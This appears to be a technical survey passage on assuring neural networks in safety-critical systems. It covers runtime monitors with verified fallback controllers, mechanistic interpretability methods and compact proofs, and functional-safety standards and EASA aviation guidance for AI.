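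Some cellular automata can carry out any computation without weights, training or real numbers. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either alive or dead, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. People have built working computers from its patterns, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether a chosen square ever comes alive. The unlimited memory comes from an unlimited grid, not from numbers of unlimited precision. A program can decide the question for a grid of 10 by 10 squares, but that grid has 2^100 possible patterns.

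### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers who can't verify a network can restrict what it does. In the Simplex architecture, the network controls the plant while a monitor checks each command. If a command could be dangerous, a switch hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, which for a car may just mean braking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the network's job.

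*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a simple switching rule, in which S is a set of safe states:

if the network's command would keep the next state in S, use it

otherwise, use the fallback's command

The system stays in S at every step because one of the two commands keeps it there. This argument doesn't mention the network's weights or units, so it works for a network of any size. It depends instead on four claims that someone has to prove:

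- the system starts in S;
- S contains no unsafe state, and the fallback never leaves it;
- the monitor's prediction covers every state the plant could really reach before the next check, including the effects of sensor error and wind;
- the monitor and the switch finish their work in time.

The last claim is easy to get wrong. A car travelling at 20 metres a second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor switches to the brakes exactly 25 metres from a wall, but the sensors, software and brakes take half a second to respond. The car travels another 10 metres before it starts braking, 15 metres from the wall, and hits the wall at about 12.6 metres a second, or 45 kilometres an hour. The monitor has to act at least 35 metres from the wall, or earlier if the network might be accelerating the car.

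ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), written for unmanned aircraft, requires evidence for the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that checks their input data. Under the standard, a situation counts as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. The 2017 edition defined "soft limits" inside the hard limits that the aircraft must never cross, so that the recovery is triggered early enough to allow for delays.

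A monitor can also miss the danger. The safety proof in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) assumes that the monitor detects every fault in the system's perception. If fog hides a wall from both the network and the monitor, the proof doesn't apply, and the monitor classifies the car's state as safe until the car crashes. A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor is less likely to fail at the same time as the network.

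*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis of an aircraft that flies in formation, recommends that designers set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms, since no monitor is perfect. The two rates trade off, because a monitor that triggers earlier misses fewer dangers but interrupts the network more often.

How often the network can act also depends on the fallback. If engineers can guarantee only half the braking strength, perhaps because the road may be wet, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, so the fallback must take over sooner. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these early takeovers by preparing several fallback controllers and calculating during operation which states each can handle in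 the current conditions.

For many systems, nobody can describe the whole safe set in advance. A monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check that it brings the system to a place where it can safely remain. A car can stop, but most aircraft can't, so their fallback may lead to a circle they can fly indefinitely. The 2021 tutorial notes that checking the path only at sampled moments doesn't strictly prove that it is safe between those moments.

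*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified fallback by running checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. This guarantee depends on the code that performs the checks and on the aircraft model that code uses.

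If the monitor fails, the formation-flying analysis requires the system to alert a human pilot and hand over control. This is a reasonable last resort when aircraft are several miles apart, but at 30 metres, the minimum separation in the tutorial's formation-flying example, the pilot may have no time to take over.

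## Explaining the whole from its parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's calculation as an algorithm that a person can follow. If they succeed, they can predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and sometimes they can prove a property with far less computation. Other methods work without this understanding. A monitor with a fallback controller can keep a system safe even if nobody knows how its network works, and a verifier can prove that the distance network f never returns more than 1 without identifying what f computes.

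### Proposing a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They test the proposal by intervening: they overwrite the values of chosen units as the network runs and measure how the output changes.

Suppose a researcher runs the distance network on readings of 0.7 and 0.2 and proposes that the first unit alone produces the output of 0.5. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests for such a proposal. A circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour. The proposal passes this test, because setting the first unit to 0 makes the output 0. A circuit is sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when the researcher overwrites everything outside it. The result of this second test depends on the value the researcher writes into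 the second unit.

| Value written into the second unit | Output for (0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/6, its average over all pairs of readings | 0.67 |
| 0.5, its value for the readings 0.2 and 0.7 | 1.0 |

Copying a value from a run on another input, as in the last row, is called activation patching. It can create a state that no real input produces. Here both units are on at once, which never happens in f.

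Researchers often report a recovery score. They choose a reference input that lacks the behaviour, copy the circuit's values into the reference run from the original run, and calculate

recovery = (patched output − reference output) / (original output − reference output)

A score of 1 should mean that the circuit accounts for the whole difference. With readings of 0.3 and 0.5 as the reference, f returns 0.2. Copying in the first unit's value of 0.5 raises the output to 0.7. This increase of 0.5, divided by the whole difference of 0.3, gives a score of 1.67. Barez and colleagues warn that scores above 1 and below 0 occur in practice and are hard to interpret.

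The survey's example of a real circuit comes from a small transformer that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. The circuit uses two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The first head stores at each position which token came before it, so the position of C stores B. The second head attends to the position whose stored token matches the current token, B, and that position contains C. These two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in this network, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger networks.

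Programs now do much of the searching for circuits. Some remove connections one at a time for as long as the behaviour persists, and others use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. The circuits they find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and components outside it may handle the edge cases. This gap matters for safety because accidents tend to happen in edge cases.

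### Why single units mislead

Each unit in the distance network has one function, but a single unit in a language model typically performs many unrelated functions, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has units, so it spreads each feature over several units.

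Four units are enough to represent six features. There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so each feature can have its own pair. When a feature is present, both units in its pair return 1. The next layer can then detect the feature that belongs to units i and j with

ReLU(hi + hj − 1)

where hi and hj are the outputs of the two units. If exactly one feature is present, this formula returns 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. But unit 1 is on for three different features, so anyone who studies it alone will find that it responds to three unrelated things. Overwriting its value disturbs all three.

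The scheme fails when features coincide. If the feature for units 1 and 2 appears together with the one for units 3 and 4, all four units return 1 and all six formulas indicate a feature. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together, such as topics, since most topics are absent from most sentences. Superposition is another reason neuron coverage, the share of units that tests activate, is a poor guide to what the tests have covered.

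### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have worked out the whole mechanism of a few small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

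The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, and a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

- Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
- Combine them into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
- For every possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)).

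The last value is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

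Several interventions support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Cutting off the ten combinations of units that carry the sines and cosines to the output made the network worse than uniform guessing.

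Nanda and colleagues also followed the mechanism through training. The network memorised its examples early, but its accuracy on other pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400, with no sign of it in the test results at that point. So a network's mechanism can change a great deal while its test score stays the same.

The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. This is about as good as a reverse-engineered explanation gets, but it isn't a proof. The 95% is an average, so the remaining 5% could in principle produce a wrong answer for some particular pair. That doesn't matter for this network, because anyone can run all 12,769 possible pairs. For a network with too many possible inputs to run, somebody has to bound the part that the explanation leaves out.

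### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. They trained 151 small transformers on it, each with one attention head and no ReLU units. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of inputs.

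The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average. Even for the inputs 50, 49, 49 and 49, the largest number gets about 53% of the total weight. The head then raises the output score of each number in proportion to its weight, so the largest number gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

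Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number b from the network's weights. The theorem states that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy over all inputs. People prove the theorem once and can then run the program on any network of the same design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

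Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the longest. A lower bound of b = 0 on the accuracy is always valid but uninformative. Gross and colleagues constructed 102 strategies, most of which use parts of the explanation to prove a bound above 0 in less time than it takes to run every input.

| Strategy | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Proved accuracy |
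|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | nothing | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the network splits into attention, copying and a direct path | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | also that simple patterns can replace the tables for attention and the direct path | 2^21, or 2 million | 61.0% |

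The cubic strategy reduces the number of inputs to check. The attention head computes a weighted average, so its result for an input such as 50, 20, 7, 31 is a mixture of its results for simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. If the network correctly outputs 50 for every one of these simpler inputs, it must also output 50 for the original input. The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different values, and it assumes the worst-case order for them.

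The sub-cubic strategies go further by treating all numbers well below the largest as a group. The explanation implies that these numbers get hardly any attention, so the program can treat the group as doing as much harm as its worst member could. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check but makes the bound less accurate, because the worst member for one part of the calculation may not be the worst for another.

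Knowing the mechanism can recover some of that loss. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is z, so its minimum is −1. A program that minimises each part separately gets 0 (at y = 0) and −11 (at y = 1), for a total of −11, although y cannot take both values at once. If the program first moves the −10y into the first part, the y terms cancel and it gets the correct minimum of −1. The same kind of rearrangement raised the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

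An ordinary circuit test sets the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to an average. These proofs instead set them to the worst values they could have, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This guarantees that the bound b is valid even if the explanation is wrong for some network. In that case, the unexplained remainder is large and b is low.

Better explanations gave better bounds. Some of the 151 networks have attention scores that follow the pattern "larger numbers get more" more closely than others do, and for these networks, proof strategies that rely on the pattern proved higher accuracies with the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers obtained by other methods.

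### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise. A table of 64 by 64 attention scores is the product of several tables of weights, and nearly all of it consists of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the finished table with that pattern lowered the proved accuracy only slightly. To reduce computation, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each weight table before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the proof had to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. Its limit on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude too high, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

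If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their sum is usually around 1, but if they all have the same sign, the sum is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why the errors cancel, and if the errors are noise, there may be no shorter way to show this than the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cases are common. More layers would give the errors more chances to combine, much as interval bounds loosen with depth.

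One proposal is to consider a typical case instead of the worst case, for example by treating unexplained errors as independent. This would probably give useful estimates for larger networks, but the estimates wouldn't be proofs, and an attacker might find inputs for which the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Even with a proved accuracy of 95.3%, the network could be wrong on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which ones. The researchers chose inputs of four numbers because those were the longest they could still check by running every case. They haven't yet shown that the method works on a practical network too large to check that way.

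### Tracing circuits in a language model

In a large language model, superposition makes the units unsuitable as parts of an explanation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore build a second model out of clearer parts. They train artificial features to reproduce the output of the original model's layers of units, with a penalty that keeps most features off at any moment. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, they use up to 30 million features. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

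In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the largest substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original in only half the cases. The tests left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. The substitute's errors in one layer feed into the next.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a fixed correction at each layer, so that the substitute's output matches the original exactly. They also copy the attention patterns from the original and hold them fixed. For that prompt, the influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

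influence = activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

Fixing the attention for one prompt, like fixing the on/off pattern of a ReLU network for one input, makes the calculation simple, but the result may not apply to another prompt. It also does not explain why the model moved information from one word to another. The corrections guarantee an exact match, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

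The evidence comes from interventions on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas, although the trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

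The researchers estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A full trace can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The trace may still have tens of thousands of connections after that.

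An engineer can treat a trace as a well-tested hypothesis about how a model produced one answer. A trace can reveal that the model reached a correct answer by an unreliable method, which no test of outputs would show, but it can't support a claim about all prompts.

### Training networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, rather than trying to untangle a network after training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated features.

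The OpenAI researchers trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task while the rest of the network was held at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

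The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing lists allowed a stronger test. In Python, a nested list ends with two brackets and a flat list with one. The network detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This method is flawed because the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. They also made it close a flat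 list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

An explanation that predicts failures on new inputs is much more useful than one that only fits the cases from which researchers derived it. Testers can look for the predicted failures directly, whereas random sampling might take a long time to find them.

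Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce leading models. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. The researchers have also trained sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network then changed which mark the ordinary network wrote. They suggest using this pairing for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, but have so far shown it only on simple tasks.

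*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in sparse transformers, but not in ordinary networks. Sparse training therefore seems to make it possible to explain individual weights, but it doesn't make existing models easier to explain.

### When several circuits fit

Two different circuits can pass the same tests. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. Write ⊕ for exclusive-or, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network has six parts:

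v1 = x2

v2 = x1 and v3 = x1

v4 = x1 ⊕ x2 and v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6, which always equals x2 because everything after v1 cancels. The output is still right if a researcher keeps only v1 and sets the other parts to 0, or keeps only v2 and v4, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. The first circuit explains the network as copying x2, and the second explains it as comparing the two inputs and then undoing the comparison. The circuits share no parts, and neither works if anything is removed from it.

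Preferring the smallest circuit selects v1 and leaves out v2, even though flipping v2 in the full network flips the output. A stricter test would let every part outside the circuit take any of its possible values, independently of the others. One changed part is then enough to make the output wrong, so the circuit must include all five parts that ever change. This test leaves only one smallest circuit, but it is almost the whole network.

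Separate networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers trained on modular addition used one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". An explanation of one network therefore needs to be checked again before it is applied to a retrained copy.

A network's behaviour may have more than one explanation, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a bound on accuracy needs only one valid proof, and a second proof based on a different account of the mechanism doesn't contradict it. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has more reason to worry, because disabling one circuit may leave another that produces the same behaviour. Predictions beyond the tested inputs are also risky if two circuits give the same outputs on those inputs but different outputs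 elsewhere. In that case, though, researchers can next test an input on which the outputs differ.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Small circuits are easier to understand, but finding the smallest one is hard. A network with 300 units has 2^300 subsets of units, as many as its possible on/off patterns. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search are intractable for ordinary layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

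These results, like those on verification, concern the worst case. Researchers can pursue weaker goals, and Hadad and colleagues compare several for a network with n parts.

| Goal | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At least one part of the circuit is essential | about log n |
| No single part can be removed | up to about n² |
| No group of parts can be removed | about n, if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it |
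| No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network | can be exponential in n |

For a network with 1,000 parts, that is about 10 checks for the weakest goal, up to a million for the second and a thousand for the third. The second goal needs more checks because the method has to go back over parts it has already tried. It doesn't have to do this if the condition in the third row holds, and the stricter tests of parts outside the circuit can guarantee that it does.

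They also found a way to tell how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. If removing a certain group of parts always breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Given many such groups, a solver can calculate the fewest parts that include a member of each, and no working circuit can be smaller. In some experiments, the circuit they found was exactly this size, which proves it was the smallest possible.

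An explanation doesn't have to be the smallest possible to be useful. The modular-addition circuit uses hundreds of units, but people can understand it because the units follow a common formula. Hardness results for minimal circuits are therefore weaker evidence about whether people can understand a network than they first appear.

### Circuits that hold between the samples

Researchers normally test a circuit on a list of inputs. In the distance network, the first unit alone passes every test in which x1 is the larger reading, but it fails when x2 is larger. Barez and colleagues warn that published results often rest on carefully selected examples and may leave out failures.

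Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to close this gap around each sample. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and ask the verifier whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. For the distance network and the circuit made of its first unit, the difference is

f(x1, x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Starting from readings of 0.7 and 0.2, this is 0 as long as neither changes by more than 0.25. With larger changes, the readings can swap order, and the verifier will find a counterexample.

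Researchers ran the same circuit search twice on each of four small image networks. One version checked each candidate circuit on samples, and the other required a proof from the verifier α,β-CROWN.

| Images | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that held for all nearby inputs | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
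| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

More than half of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to those researchers had used to find them. Adding one to three parts on average was enough to produce circuits that provably hold throughout the same neighbourhoods. The sampled search took less than a second, so most of the computing time goes into the proofs.

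Similarly, circuits that worked with the parts outside them set to zero or to their averages often stopped working when those parts took other values that nearby inputs could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits still worked, depending on the network and the method. Again, the researchers could find circuits of about the same size that provably worked with all such values.

Like proofs of local robustness, these proofs cover only small changes to particular images. They also show only that the circuit and the network agree. Even if a circuit of 19 image filters matches the network perfectly, someone still has to work out what the filters detect and whether that is a sensible basis for the decision.

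## Assembling the evidence that standards and regulators ask for

A proof, a failure rate from tests and a working monitor each support part of the claim that a system is safe, but somebody still has to decide whether the whole system may be used in a plant or an aircraft. To support that decision, engineers combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulators set out what the argument must include, although many of their rules for neural networks are still drafts.

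### Joining separate results

Take a chemical plant in which a small network decides when to trigger the emergency shut-off. A verifier has proved that the network decides correctly for every input in a domain. If an input lies outside the domain, a monitor should trigger the shut-off instead. Engineers call each occasion on which the plant needs the shut-off a demand. For any one demand,

P(failure) ≤ P(input inside the domain and network wrong) + P(input outside the domain and monitor misses it)

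The proof makes the first term zero. For the second, the engineers check records of 3,000 independent demands and find every input inside the domain. The 3/n bound then puts the share of inputs outside it below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. They also test the monitor on 300 inputs from outside the domain. It catches them all, so by the same bound it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives a failure probability below 1 in 100,000. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the product is about 90%.

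Testing the whole shut-off directly would take 300,000 demands without a failure to establish the same limit. The engineers needed 3,300 observations and a proof, but they had to make more assumptions. The 300 test inputs must resemble the strange inputs the plant will produce, the running program must match the formula in the proof, and the definition of "correct" must match what the plant needs.

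A safety case states each of these assumptions as a claim and attaches evidence to it. A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. For example, if the plant replaces a sensor, the old records may no longer show how often inputs leave the domain, and the engineers have to collect new records or weaken the claim.

How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. NASA (2024) compiled the kinds of evidence that a trained component in an aircraft needs, but did not settle when that evidence is sufficient.

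### Functional safety and IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, and the car, machinery and railway industries have adapted it. It covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. A safety function, such as the plant's shut-off, brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard arises.

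Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. Safety functions belong to the second step. Suppose the plant's pipe overheats once in ten years, and someone would be injured if the shut-off then failed. If the owner can tolerate one such injury in 5,000 years, the shut-off may fail on at most 1 demand in 500. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. A limit of 1 in 500 falls in level 2, which covers failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. For a system that acts continuously, level 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

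IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently. Hardware parts wear out at random times, so engineers calculate a failure rate from data about the parts. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from a mistake in the design and recur until somebody changes it. For software, the standard mainly prescribes a development process. Engineers write the safety requirements, turn them into a design and then code, and test each stage against the one it came from. The standard recommends more techniques at higher safety integrity levels.

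These methods assume that somebody wrote the design from the requirements. A reviewer who finds the condition "temperature above 90" in a program can ask which requirement it serves, and code that serves none is suspicious. No one can answer that question about a weight of −0.318 in a trained network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace therefore called the traceability objectives in aviation's software rules irrelevant to trained networks. Cofer saw the central problem as showing that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

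In 2024 ISO/IEC observed in TR 5469 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it.

### Classes, usage levels and three stages

TR 5469 helps engineers decide how far the existing rules still apply. It covers three situations: AI used inside a safety function, a conventional safety function for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop a safety function.

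The report sorts AI technology into classes by whether engineers can show that it complies with existing functional safety standards.

| Class | What engineers can do | A likely example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Apply the existing standards | The distance network, whose two units anyone can check by hand |
| II | Add further methods that make up for what the existing standards can't cover | A collision-avoidance network with five inputs |
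| III | Find no known set of methods that is sufficient | A large language model that decides when to shut down a reactor |

The usage level describes what the AI does in the system. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function while the system runs. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the design separates the two well enough to prevent this. Levels A and B each have two sublevels, depending on whether the function can make decisions automatically.

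Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a car's conventional emergency brake fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and engineers install a new AI system to plan the car's route through traffic. If the new system gets the car into twice as many emergencies, the brake will fail twice as often per year, although nobody has changed the brake.

Class and level together indicate the risk. A language model that suggests names for a plant's weekly reports can be in class III and still pose no problem, because it is at level D. The same model inside the shut-off would be in class III at level A, for which engineers have no adequate methods.

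Where engineers can't show compliance directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, engineers choose which properties matter, how to achieve them and what criteria to use for acceptance. For a pedestrian detector, the first stage might require enough photographs taken at night, the second a limit on missed pedestrians, and the third a check that the car's computer runs the same network the team tested. The division helps because each stage can fail separately, and even a perfect training method can't make up for missing photographs.

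A technical report can only inform, so it contains no requirements, and a manufacturer can't claim conformity to TR 5469.

### The standards still in progress

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a technical specification, which is a type of document that can contain requirements. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application. That part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

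A different specification, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and other ways to evaluate AI systems. National bodies voted on the first final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between July and September 2025, but it went back to the committee in October. The American standards institute's shop lists a second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The 2025 draft offers guidance and doesn't specify a single approach for all systems, so an organisation could follow it without proving anything about its network.

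IEC 61508 is due for a third edition, its first new edition since 2010. The draft of its fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), adds definitions for classes of AI software. Voting on the draft closed in May 2025. A catalogue entry for the European version listed 7 September 2026 as the publication date but still marked the document as unpublished.

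### EASA's W-shaped process

Aviation has gone further than most industries, partly because its existing rules are so strict. Safety engineers classify each way an aircraft function could fail by its effect, from none to catastrophic. They then assign each component a Design Assurance Level (DAL), from E (failure has no safety effect) to A (failure could be catastrophic), and higher levels require more evidence. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that no commercial aircraft contained AI components at the time.

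Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autopilots, extended the V into a W to include data and training. EASA expected the W-shaped process to become a key step towards approving machine learning in aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

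| Step | What engineers do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Decide what the network must do within the larger system | Written requirements |
| Data management | Collect, label and divide the data | Separate sets for training, comparison and testing |
| Learning process management | Choose measures, candidate designs, software and hardware before training | A record of decisions |
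| Model training | Train candidates and select the best | One trained network |
| Learning process verification | Run that network on test data and study its failures | Measured performance |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | The program that will fly |
| Inference model verification | Check running time, memory and whether performance survived the conversion | Measurements on the aircraft's hardware |
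| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly | An audit of the earlier steps |
| Requirements verification | Check the complete system against its requirements | Evidence for certification |

Two of these steps, learning process verification and inference model verification, require measured results about the network. The data steps depend mainly on how carefully the team worked, because "complete and representative data" is hard to measure.

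*MLEAP*, an EASA research project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, confirmed how hard it is to show that data are complete and representative. The researchers tried assessment methods on data for aviation tasks that included finding damage in photographs of aircraft and replacing the ACAS Xu lookup table with a network. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No method they tested could isolate any of these factors, and every method needed careful interpretation by experts, but the researchers still found the methods useful for organising an assessment. An auditor can therefore confirm that a team assessed its data, but can't yet rely on a number to show that the data are complete.

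### From guidance to European regulation

EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2), and leaves advanced automation (Level 3) for later. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. Until formal rules exist, companies seeking approval can use it to see what the agency is likely to expect. Luettig and colleagues criticised the paper for giving little detail on how to meet its objectives.

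EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for turning the guidance into rules, divides that work into four tasks. The first two create a general framework and advice on complying with it. The other two adapt the rules for particular parts of aviation, starting with those named in the EU's AI Act and then moving to others such as aerodromes.

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA intends it to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems while maintaining aviation's current level of safety. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and networks that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a common way of training controllers by trial and error. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial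 Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that reinforcement learning would come later, along with generative AI.

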